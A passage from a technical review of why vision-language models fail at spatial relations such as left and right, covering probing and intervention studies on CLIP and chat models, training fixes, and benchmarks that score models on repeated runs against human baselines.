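To test the first explanation, Kamath and colleagues searched the captions in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images and their captions. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was trained on this collection. Common spatial prepositions such as "under" and "left of" appeared in less than 0.2% of the captions, not counting non-spatial uses such as "under $25".

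A model can learn little about position from many of these captions. "Left" can mean the viewer's left or the left of a person in the photograph, and "under" can describe a ball under a desk or a ball under water, which look very different. One caption containing "behind" is a joke about a late bus, and its image shows no bus. In other captions the preposition is easy to guess, as in "a house above water".

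Like word order, prepositions are seldom needed to match captions to images in CLIP's training. A batch of captions may mention several breeds of dog, but it will almost never contain two captions that differ only in a preposition.

Three years later, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, compared LAION with other training collections. They searched for spatial words and inspected 100 matches from each collection to estimate what share of its captions described a spatial relation visible in the image. The estimates were 0.1% for LAION-2B, 2.2% for Molmo's training data, 3.7% for COCO's captions and 4.7% for LLaVA-1.5's training data. For comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions.

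They attribute the shortage to reporting bias, the habit of leaving out what seems obvious or unimportant. Most people would write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" suggests that the side matters. More captions written in the same way will not fix this, and the missing skills did not appear with larger models, more data or captions translated from other languages. However, for the same COCO images, the instructions used to create LLaVA's and Molmo's data produced two to three times as many descriptions of position and number as COCO's own instructions.

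The rarity of prepositions in captions cannot be the whole explanation, because 0.1% of two billion captions is still about two million. In the 2023 study, Kamath and colleagues trained CLIP further on four million LAION captions with prepositions, but its score on What'sUp, where guessing gets 25%, rose only from 31.0% to 33.1%.

The researchers then added a copy of each caption with the opposite preposition, so that CLIP had to tell the two apart. Its training loss stayed at about 5.0, compared with 0.01 without the added captions, and its What'sUp score fell to 29.3%. CLIP had learned to narrow the choice to the two captions but not to pick the right one. They also tried subtracting each caption's average score across many unrelated images, in case some captions score high with any image. That made little difference to the What'sUp score.

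### What CLIP's image vector retains

CLIP represents an image as a single list of numbers, or vector. Kamath and colleagues used arithmetic on these vectors to test whether "on" and "under" change the vector in the same way for every object. If they do, taking the vector for a mug on a table, subtracting the vector for a mug under a table and adding the vector for a bowl under a table should give something close to the vector for a bowl on a table.

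This worked for 9% of 7,200 such analogies, averaged over four CLIP-type models. Random choice among the four photographs of the bowl would score 25%. The models probably scored lower because the result usually stayed closest to its starting point, the bowl under the table. The same test with colours (red mug − yellow mug + yellow bowl) worked for 61%. The test suggests that CLIP has no general representation of "on", but the vector could still contain some information about position.

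Researchers can detect such information more directly with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property such as "left" or "right", usually from a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network. If the probe works on new images, the information is present in a simple form. But the probe learned which numbers predict the property, and the model itself may never use them for that purpose.

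*Discarded or Unreachable?* applies probes to ten CLIP-type encoders. It first isolates the part of the vector that changes sign when the image is mirrored:

z⁻ = ½ [z(image) − z(mirrored image)]

Here z is the encoder's vector, and whatever the photograph and its mirror image have in common cancels out in z⁻. On What'sUp photographs, a probe could read left or right from z⁻ with 77–99% accuracy, depending on the encoder. But the encoders averaged only 50% when matching the same photographs to captions, no better than guessing.

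The image vectors contained the left-right information, but comparing them with caption vectors did not recover it. The direction in which "left" and "right" photographs differ was almost perpendicular to the direction in which "left" and "right" captions differ. For nine of the ten encoders, a search through a million captions found no pair that scored much above chance. For the tenth, it found a pair that typically scored 68%.

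A second test, which used composite images of two objects that can swap places on a plain background, had a different outcome. The image vector almost always encoded whether the objects were side by side or one above the other. But for nine of the ten encoders, a probe could not recover which object was on which side. The encoders compute features for each patch of the image before pooling them into one vector. The patch features still contained this information, so pooling had lost it.

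The two kinds of picture probably give different results because only the composites require the vector to record which object is in which place. Both places are always occupied in the composites, whereas in the What'sUp photographs one object moves while the table stays put, so the vector only has to record that something is on the left. Cluttered photographs seem to be more like the composites, since probes on the image vector scored only 48–53% on left/right examples from Visual Spatial Reasoning.

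The same work also offers a repair that needs no training. For "a dog to the left of a sofa", it adds a term to the usual matching score:

[t(sofa) − t(dog)] · (1/N) Σ xⱼ pⱼ

Here t is the vector for an object's name, pⱼ is the feature vector of patch j, N is the number of patches, and xⱼ is the patch's horizontal position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The method also rescales the sum to a standard length. The term is large when patches that match "sofa" are on the right and patches that match "dog" are on the left.

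In tests on 118,287 COCO images, an encoder had to rank an image above others with the same two kinds of object in the reverse arrangement, and this method raised accuracy from 51–53% to 81–96%. The meaning of "left" comes from the researchers' formula rather than from CLIP, so the result shows that the patch features locate the dog and the sofa. The method also requires a query already divided into two objects and a relation. When an automatic parser had to divide freely worded queries, average accuracy fell from 87% to 63%.

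### Learning left and right from scratch

A lack of captions that state relations does not seem to be the main problem, because training on such captions did not solve it. *Discarded or Unreachable?* reports on 24 CLIP models trained from scratch on about 374,000 images, with true relations stated in up to 100% of the captions. The models averaged 50.0% on left and right regardless of that share, and their vectors for "left" and "right" remained almost identical. Making half of the relations false had no detectable effect.

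CLIP's training method can nevertheless teach a model to tell left from right in a simpler setting. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, used "images" that were rows of ten pixels. A number in a pixel stood for an object, and the captions had the form "17 is on the left of 19". They kept some objects out of all the two-object training images, then tested the model on pairs of those objects.

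The model learned to describe the unseen pairs correctly. Training with more kinds of object helped a great deal, but showing the same pairs in more arrangements had little effect. In a version with small two-dimensional images, accuracy on unseen pairs reached 98%.

Yamamoto and colleagues traced this ability to attention, the step in which a network decides how much weight to give each part of its input. Each pixel's representation is the sum of a code for the object (E) and a code for its position (P), so the attention score splits into four terms:

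(E + P) W (E + P)ᵀ = E W Eᵀ + E W Pᵀ + P W Eᵀ + P W Pᵀ

The second term, E W Pᵀ, where W holds learned weights, changed steadily from one side of the image to the other. As a result, some parts of the network gave more weight to whichever object was on the right, and others to whichever was on the left. Removing this term reduced left/right accuracy to about 50%, although the model could still recognise which objects were present.

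So CLIP's design does not rule out learning left and right. The small model had advantages that web training lacks, since its images contained nothing else and its training batches often included both a caption and its reverse. But the reversed captions cannot be the only reason it succeeded, because *Discarded or Unreachable?* also put exact left/right counterfactuals into training batches for natural images, and accuracy stayed between 47% and 53%.

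For CLIP-type matchers, the evidence therefore favours a combination of the three explanations. Captions and the training task do little to teach the models to connect "left" with one side of an image. Pooling also discards information about which object is where in complicated scenes. In simple scenes that information survives pooling, but matching the image to a caption does not make use of it.

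### A readable relation that the image did not supply

Most chat models pass many patch features to a language model instead of one vector, so they do not have the same pooling problem. Probes can often read positions from their internal states, but *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. The study tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about where one object is relative to another from the camera's position, first with the photograph and then with a plain grey image. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50%.

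| Relation | Probe | Model, photograph | Model, grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above/below | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| In front/behind | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 |

The model's left/right answers clearly depended on the photograph. Above and below were the easiest relations to decode with the probe, yet the model answered above/below questions equally well without the photograph, and about equally well with a photograph from a different question.

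Liao and colleagues then amplified the signal associated with "above" and "below" inside the model. Accuracy rose by about 21 points, but it also rose by 19 points with the grey image, so the change had mostly strengthened a tendency that did not depend on the picture, rather than recovering hidden knowledge. The model got about 99% of the "above" cases right but only 40% of the "below" cases.

The researchers conclude that the probe was reading this preference for "above", but a preference that is the same for every question cannot by itself explain how the probe told the two kinds of question apart 94% of the time. The probe must have used something that varied, such as the names of the objects (lamps are usually above tables) or information from the image that the model did not use. A probe on the grey-image runs could separate these possibilities.

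In-front/behind accuracy was below chance with the photograph and rose towards 50% without it, so the model was using visual information, but incorrectly. Accuracy was still only 32.7% when the question asked which object was "closer" or "farther", so the wording was not the cause. Liao and colleagues found broadly the same pattern for the three kinds of relation in 14 models from six families.

### Mirroring the position code

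A more direct way to test whether a model uses some information is to change it and see whether the answer changes. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with the position code, the numbers that give an image encoder each patch's row and column. For an image W patches wide, they replaced each column number w with W − 1 − w and left the pixels unchanged, so the encoder treated each patch as if it were in the mirrored column.

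They compared the answers with those for a photograph that had actually been flipped. The test used 383 left/right questions from CV-Bench, a collection of questions about existing photographs. In a separate test, they mirrored the position numbers that the language model assigns to the patches. The last two columns cover only questions that the model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped photograph. All figures are percentages.

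| Model | Original answers that match the flipped photograph's | Answers that match it after mirroring the encoder's code | Answers changed by mirroring the encoder's code | Answers changed by mirroring the language model's positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 46.0 | 87.5 | 83.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6 | 93.2 | 95.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3 | 89.6 | 93.9 | 2.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 | 2.5 |

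Changing the encoder's code was therefore enough to reverse most answers. Cui and colleagues point out that this is partly expected, because mirroring the column numbers is almost the same as moving the patches. Each question also has only two options, so any disturbance that changes the answer reverses it. Shifting the code by half the width of the image also changed 78–84% of the answers.

Other rearrangements of the columns help separate the effect of reversing left and right from the effect of disturbing the columns at all. Rearrangements that kept the two objects in their original order changed 19–50% of the answers, those that reversed the order changed 60–74%, and the exact mirror image changed 84–96%. On What'sUp, where disturbance alone could also produce the answers "on" or "under", mirroring turned 72–95% of the left/right answers into their opposites.

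Editing the language model's positions had almost no effect. In Qwen2.5-VL this is weak evidence, because the edit hardly alters the language model's calculations. The edit is much larger in InternVL3-2B, but it changed only 2.5% of answers. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also traces the main signal for the order of objects to the image encoder, with a weaker one forming in the language model. Amplifying these signals corrected some errors on natural images.

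The vertical code matters for some relations too. Mirroring the row numbers changed 78–84% of "on" and "under" answers on What'sUp in three models, so the weak result for above and below in *Decodable Is Not Grounded* does not apply to every vertical relation. Mirroring also changed 44% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about which object was farther away. Things higher in a photograph are often farther away, so height is a useful shortcut. When this cue was clear, both the model's answers and the correct answers agreed with it 85% of the time.

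If the encoder supplies left and right, something later in the process must cause many of the errors. Cui and colleagues found that 64.3% of the errors on CV-Bench matched the model's answer to a blank image. This is weak evidence that the models ignored the picture, because correct answers also often match the blank-image answer when there are only two options. Errors matched it more often than correct answers did only on left-right questions, and only in the two Qwen2.5-VL models (93.2% of errors against 62.5% of correct answers in the smaller model, and 65.8% against 49.9% in the larger).

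Swapping the two objects in the question is more revealing because the answer should reverse, but for 64–93% of the errors it did not. These models may have failed to connect the relation with the right object, answered from one object's position in the picture and ignored the other, or located an object wrongly.

### The pull of other spatial words

The answer options can also keep a model from using information it has. Ma and colleagues examined 55 extreme cases in which models failed once a third direction was added to the options, and found that the added word accounted for 97.7% of the errors.

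The picture still affected the models internally. Their attention covered nearly the same regions with two options as with three. When the models answered wrongly, a probe recovered the correct relation 99.8% of the time. With a blank image, the probe scored 13.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the 99.8% accuracy depended on information from the picture.

To find where the answer changed, Ma and colleagues copied the internal state at the last word of the two-option question into the three-option run. Copying from about 60% of the way through the language model onward restored the correct answer, and copying in the other direction made a correct answer wrong. The copied state may already contain the choice of answer as well as the visual relation, so the experiment shows where the model settles on an answer but not exactly how the added word displaces the correct one.

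### Facts a model reports but does not use

Models make other errors when a question requires them to use a relation. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, asked three Qwen3.5 models about the relation between two objects. In a separate request, they described a change of coordinates and asked for the relation after the change. A third request did the same but stated the original relation. A fourth contained the same relation word but marked it as irrelevant. The table gives the number of correct answers for 47 scenes.

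| Model | Original relation | After the change | After the change, relation stated | After the change, word marked irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 35 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42 | 11 | 37 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41 | 4 | 47 | 14 |

The two larger models could usually report the relation, and could usually work out the change when told the relation, but they rarely did both in one request. The smallest model did poorly even when told the relation, so it probably had trouble working out the change.

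A larger experiment used the number of objects, instead of their positions, as the starting fact. Qwen3.5-9B reported 100 of 160 starting numbers correctly but got the final answer wrong for 50 of those. Stating the starting number corrected all 50 answers. Among cases where the starting number was reported correctly, the final answer was wrong in 62% for the 4B model, 50% for the 9B model and 11% for the 27B model.

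Zhang and Lu conclude that the gap narrows as models grow, but their results for relations point the other way. The 27B model answered only four of the changed questions correctly, so it must have failed on at least 37 of the 41 relations it had reported, compared with at least 31 of 42 for the 9B model. The experiments also do not prove that a model had the relation available when it failed, because it might work out a relation only when asked about it directly.

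### Training changes that helped

Several groups improved chat models by training them on tasks that address these errors. Ma and colleagues used preference training, which gives a model a right and a wrong answer to the same question and makes the right one more likely relative to the wrong one. Every image showed the same two objects, a pyramid and a ring. The training changed only the language model, not the image encoder.

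Zhang and Lu trained Qwen3.5-9B to judge statements about scenes. One version learned only the correct verdicts, with equal shares of examples from four types of task. Another also learned to state the relevant facts and how they changed at each step. A third learned from written explanations. The table shows accuracy in percent. Ma and colleagues again count a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly for every order of the options, while Zhang and Lu report pair accuracy on matched true and false statements.

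| Study and training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, nine models | Four options, average of six test sets | 27.8 | 62.1 |
| Ma and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Four options, What'sUp subset B | 6.4 | 56.0 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | Four options, average of six test sets | 69.1 | 81.0 |
| Zhang and Lu, verdicts only | Pairs of statements | 44.5 | 74.0 |
| Zhang and Lu, verdicts and intermediate facts | Pairs of statements | 44.5 | 86.8 |
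| Zhang and Lu, written explanations | Pairs of statements | 44.5 | 15.3 |

Better vision is an unlikely explanation for the improvement in the first three rows, since the encoder did not change and the training images showed just one pair of objects. The improvement is strong evidence that these models had not been using all the information they received. Qwen3-VL-8B gained less because it started much higher, with near-perfect two-option scores on What'sUp. Ordinary training on the correct answers worked about as well as preference training, but prompting the models to avoid the error did not fix it.

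In Zhang and Lu's experiment, learning the verdicts alone accounted for 29 of the 42 points gained, and the intermediate facts added the other 13. Accuracy across all statements rose much less, from 56.5% to 58.3%. That figure includes statements that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, which the model was less likely to recognise after training.

Swapping parts between two models also suggests that spatial gains come from the language model. SpatialLadder is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra spatial training. Cui and colleagues combined its language model with the original image encoder and recovered the full improvement on CV-Bench. The original language model with SpatialLadder's image encoder scored about four points below the original model, perhaps because SpatialLadder's two parts had adapted to each other. This is one model, so other kinds of spatial training may work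 differently.

The best-supported explanation for many left/right errors in open chat models of the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families is that the models encode the relevant information but fail to use it. The evidence for this explanation is weaker for above/below errors, where some models give a habitual answer, and for depth errors, where they can misuse the visual evidence.

### When written reasoning lowers accuracy

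Asking a model to write out its reasoning often helps in mathematics, but it may not help the model use what it has encoded. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks and found that accuracy was about 3% lower on average when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

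Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 62.7% when it answered directly and 59.7% when it reasoned first. Reasoning first lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 76.1% on the three-dimensional part of CV-Bench, but raised it from 55.4% to 57.1% on 3DSRBench, which also tests three-dimensional relations. Of eight versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with additional training in reasoning, seven did not beat the original's direct answers, although two of those seven came within 0.2 points.

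Kancheti and colleagues suggest that written reasoning leads models to invent visual details. They replaced the images with grey ones and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76% of the time when answering directly but 43% after reasoning. ViGoRL, a reasoning model, placed a cave at the bottom of a grey image and gave coordinates for it. These results show that written reasoning can introduce false details when there is no picture, but not that such details cause most errors on real photographs.

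The reasoning prompt made little difference to OpenAI's models compared with the direct prompt, lowering GPT-5's score from 69.7% to 69.0% and raising GPT-4o's from 65.1% to 65.6%. Their written reasoning was also much shorter than that of the open models, which Kancheti and colleagues suggest may protect them from inventing details. Outside researchers cannot probe or edit the internal states of commercial models, so the evidence that models encode information they don't use comes from open models and may not apply to commercial ones.

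## Repeated runs on questions people find easy

Researchers can't run probes on commercial models, but they can ask them the same question many times. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly on the first try and wrongly on the second. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish a model that always fails the same 3% of questions from one that fails each question 3% of the time, since both score 97% on average.

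In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart. They gave 18 models 544 short tasks that most people can do without special knowledge, and ran each task six times. In one task, the model must count how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Images are included in 316 of the tasks, and the rest are text puzzles such as reordering a string of letters.

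### From candidate questions to families

The prompts come in 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variants. The variants change details such as names or layout but require the same skill, and the right answer may differ between them.

Kelly and colleagues wrote new seeds and kept only those that at least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.5, got wrong at least once in four tries. They chose variants the same way, using two more models, which gave them 315 families of five. Four people then answered each seed, and the researchers dropped the 64 families whose seed fewer than three people had solved. They dropped another 115 after an audit for ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and variants that changed the task. Finally, they cut one variant from each remaining family: one the audit had flagged or, if there was none, a redundant one that models found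 easy.

### At least one success, or no failures

Two measures describe repeated tries. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k tries is correct. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k are. If a model gets c of n tries right, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With six tries and k = 4, the scores for one prompt are as follows (in percent).

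| Correct tries out of six | Single try | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
| 4 | 67 | 100 | 7 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 33 | 93 | 0 |
| 1 | 17 | 67 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A family's strict score is the product of its four prompts' "all four" scores, so it is the probability of getting 16 tries out of 16 right, four on each prompt. Suppose a model tries each prompt six times and gets only one try wrong. It has answered 23 of 24 tries correctly, or 96%, but its family score is 33%.

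The lenient family score requires one correct answer in the 16 tries, on any of the four prompts. Every model scored at least 98.5%, including one that got almost a third of single tries wrong. Tossing a coin on yes/no questions would nearly always pass too. Kelly and colleagues treat this score as the upper limit of a model's capability and report the gap between it and the strict score, but that gap is nearly the same as 100 minus the strict score. The share of single prompts that a model solves at least once in four tries is better evidence of what it can do.

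### Failures that repeat

The table shows the five best models and two others. The last column gives the family score each model would have if its errors were spread randomly across all tries.

| Model | Single try | At least one of four | All four | Family, all 16 | Family, if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 70 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 | 65 |
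| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 | 0.2 |

The top five models average about 97% on a single try. If tries were independent, a model with that accuracy would be right on all 16 tries for about 61% of questions (0.97¹⁶). The five models averaged 85.8%, so their errors must cluster on particular questions.

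A model's errors cluster in single prompts much more than in families of similar prompts. If a model's results on the four prompts of a family were unrelated, its family score would be its "all four" score raised to the fourth power. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that would be 77.4%, and the actual figure is 80.5%. The family scores of the 12 best models were only 2 to 8 points above the scores calculated this way, and in most of the families a model failed, it only ever got one prompt wrong. A model that miscounts the objects in one picture can usually count them in a very similar one. Kelly and colleagues take this as evidence that the errors don't come from a missing skill, since a model without the skill should fail the whole family.

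GPT-6.2 Astra is extremely consistent. It solved 97.9% of prompts at least once in four tries and 97.5% every time, so hardly any prompt produced a mixture of right and wrong answers. It got about 11 of the 544 prompts wrong on all four tries. Its errors are better described as consistent failures on particular prompts than as random mistakes, and asking the same questions again would reveal almost none of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is erratic, with a gap of 31 percentage points between the same two measures.

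Different models also tend to fail the same prompts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant was failed on 78 of 108 tries, while the other three prompts had 11 failures in total. It passed a manual check, but the four-person test covered only the seeds, so it is unclear how many people would get it right. An audit found that 3% of the answers marked wrong may have been correct. If each model had an equal number of these, they would make up about one in eight of GPT-6.2 Astra's few failures.

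### Errors in reading the picture

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 assign a cause to one wrong answer from each failed combination of model and prompt. It attributed 73% of these answers to visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% to visual perception.

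Part of the 73% reflects the make-up of the test, since 58% of the prompts include images. But errors were still at least about twice as common on prompts with images as on those without. The 73% also describes weak models more than strong ones, because the five best models produced only about 9% of all the failures.

In 40% of the failed combinations, the answer was nearly right, either off by one or with a single wrong element. Objects that partly hide one another, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to 16%. Only 8% of wrong answers came from solving the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise. These errors are the closest in the exam to the language priors that dominated early VQA, and they are now a small share of failures, at least on these questions.

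The family scores by type of task show how much the models differ (in percent).

| Model | Maths and symbols | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 96.0 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5 | 83.7 | 73.1 | 69.9 |
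| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 74.3 | 62.4 |

Vision is the weakest category for five of the six models. GPT-6.2 Astra instead scores lowest on reasoning and language, but that category has only 18 families, so two failed families are enough to explain the result.

Extra reasoning helped least with vision. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for the maths and symbols family fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. This is likely because a model can check a calculation by redoing it, but if it has misread the picture, further reasoning starts from the same mistake. GPT-5 also did not improve with more reasoning effort on the impossible-object test, which fits this explanation.

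### People under the every-time rule

People scored lower on the exam than its name suggests. They worked with pen and paper, without calculators or other aids, and typically took about a minute per question. On the 136 seeds in the final test, they got 494 of 544 answers right, or 90.8%. The five best models all scored higher than this on a single try, even though the researchers had favoured people by keeping only seeds that at least three of the four participants solved. On the 315 candidate seeds, people scored 80.3%.

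All four people were right on 86 of the 136 seeds, or 63%. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.5% of prompts right in all four runs. These figures aren't equivalent, because four people answering once each are likely to vary more than one person answering four times.

Kelly and colleagues did not test anyone on all 16 tries in a family, but people's average family score cannot be higher than their single-try accuracy of 90.8%, because anyone who gets all 16 answers right must have got the seed right the first time. Their score would probably be well below that limit. If each person always gave the same answer to the same prompt, and errors on the four prompts were unrelated, it would be 0.908⁴, or 68%. If every try were independent, it would be 21%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%, with a margin of error of about four points, so it is level with the upper limit for people and probably far above what they would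 actually score.

The every-time rule therefore gives no reason to think that the best models are less reliable than people on this exam as a whole, but models compare less well on images. Among the candidate seeds, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on maths and symbols (76%), and the reverse was true of the 18 models. Object counting and reading text in images were among the tasks people did best on and models did worst on. People's mistakes were mostly slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

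### Questions chosen because models failed them

A test made only of questions that models have failed, such as AdVQA, will exaggerate how often models fail. *Humanity's First Exam* had a much milder rule, under which one error in 20 tries by any of five models was enough to admit a seed. A question that every model answers correctly 97% of the time would pass that filter 46% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰). Also, 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so no one had chosen the questions to defeat them.

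The scores are still too low to serve as estimates for simple questions in general. Such an estimate would require counting the questions that no model failed and adding them back in. The selection of questions that models fail will also continue. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports on a public contest for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. The contest is open until 15 December 2026, and winning entries are expected to shape later versions of the exam.

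Selection is a bigger problem for *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a set of 235 questions from EPFL, a Swiss university. In October 2025, students on a graduate AI course each proposed five questions that seemed easy for people but that leading chatbots had failed. Only 43 of the 235 questions ask for a written answer about an image. The researchers ran each of those questions four times (scores in percent).

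| Model | Average over four tries | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.5 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.7 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0 | 44.2 |

Santelmo and colleagues do not report how often models were right all four times, but the two columns give a possible range. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 115 of 172 tries and solved 33 of the 43 questions at least once, so it must have solved between 16 and 27 questions (37–63%) all four times.

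The newer models score far above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were both available when the students wrote the questions. Some of that gap is progress, but some probably comes from how the questions were selected. Santelmo and colleagues acknowledge that the students mainly targeted two models, so the questions may reflect those models' weaknesses. They also had no human baseline, so the results don't confirm that people find the questions easy. Counting objects in images remained hard for every model, with a best score of 57%, but that category had only 21 questions.

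### What a scene implies

*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, from Scale AI and the company Elorian, tests the ability to recognize what a scene implies without showing it. A model might have to judge whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or explain why someone has stopped running after a bus. Of the 522 tasks, 288 use images and 234 use videos. Models and people write their own answers, and each answer must meet every criterion on a short list.

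This test is less open to the selection objection, because tasks had to be clear and reviewers had to agree on them, but no model had to have failed them. Reviewers rejected tasks that needed only sharp eyesight or expert knowledge. Of the 3,466 tasks annotators wrote, 15% passed all three rounds of review. Requiring reviewers to agree unanimously does favour people, because it removes the questions on which people differ.

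Twenty people scored 93.1%, and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models in the original study, scored 53.6%. Scale Labs has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4% on its leaderboard. These are single-try scores. The next table compares them with single-try scores on *Humanity's First Exam* for models tested on both, sometimes with slightly different reasoning settings.

| | *Humanity's First Exam* | *Humanity's Sixth Sense* |
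|---|---|---|
| People | 90.8 | 93.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1 | 55.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1 | 41.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7 | 40.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 21.0 |

Apart from Gemini 4 Argon, the models rank in the same order on both tests, so the tests seem to measure some of the same abilities. But people find the two tests about equally easy, while models that beat people on the first score around 40 points or more below people on the second, so how easy people find a question is a poor guide to how well a model will do on it.

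Video is only a small part of the reason, because GPT-6 Astra scored 55.6% on the image tasks alone. Tools for manipulating the images and more reasoning brought modest gains.

The researchers sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause. They attributed 53% to mistakes in perception, 41% to mistakes in inferring what the scene does not show, and 5% to faulty logic. Perception here includes judging size, fit and which way something faces. The most common specific errors were missing the decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role (20%). When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so these errors also depend more on the particular scene than on chance.

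## How to design a visual test that regularities alone cannot pass

Most of the misleading results in earlier tests came from design choices: which pictures to use, which answers to offer, how to count successes and whom to compare the models with. There are usually better choices, but they leave fewer questions, cost more money or make the test less realistic.

### Choosing the pictures

Forks usually lie to the left of plates, so a model that has learned this pattern from everyday photographs can seem to tell left from right. Matched photographs, such as those in What'sUp, prevent this mistake because they differ only in the objects' positions. Staging every photograph takes work, however, and the range of scenes is narrow.

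*TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) uses pictures that contain nothing familiar. A program draws maze-like patterns in three categories that differ in topology, meaning properties such as the number of separate pieces or holes, which stretching and bending do not change. These properties belong to the whole pattern, so a model should not be able to identify the category from any small part of it. The question and its five answer options never change, so the text contains no clue either. The program can also draw far more patterns than a model could memorise.

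Two of the five options are never right. A model that picks at random among all five should score 20%, and one that always picks the same one of the other three should score 33.3%. On 300 images at the easiest level, seven models available in 2025 scored between 12.0% (OpenAI's o3) and 33.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each model spread its answers over the options in nearly the same way for all three categories, so the images had little or no influence on which option it chose.

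Zhou and colleagues also observe that models with stronger reasoning scored lower than others from the same company, and suggest that reasoning may interfere with perception. Their results can't show this, because the ranking reflects which letters the models prefer. If a model's answers don't depend on the image, its accuracy is a third of the share of its answers that are among the three possible options. By that rule, o3 scored 12% because it chose an impossible option almost two thirds of the time.

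This design blocks nearly every shortcut, but it is hard to know what failure on such patterns implies for photographs. There is also no human score to show how difficult the patterns are for people.

### Removing questions that text-only models can answer

Test designers who start from existing questions usually check them by running models without the images, but they need to correct the results for guessing. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model without the images kept 83% of its accuracy on the benchmark BLINK and 85% on MathVerse, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams. Corrected for guessing, those figures fell to 27% for BLINK and 66% for MathVerse.

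A common next step is to delete the questions that language models can answer from the text alone. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) used this method to build MMStar. Eight language models tried to answer 22,401 questions from six benchmarks without the images. The researchers kept the 11,607 questions that at most two models got right, and three experts then selected 1,500 that needed the image and covered a range of skills.

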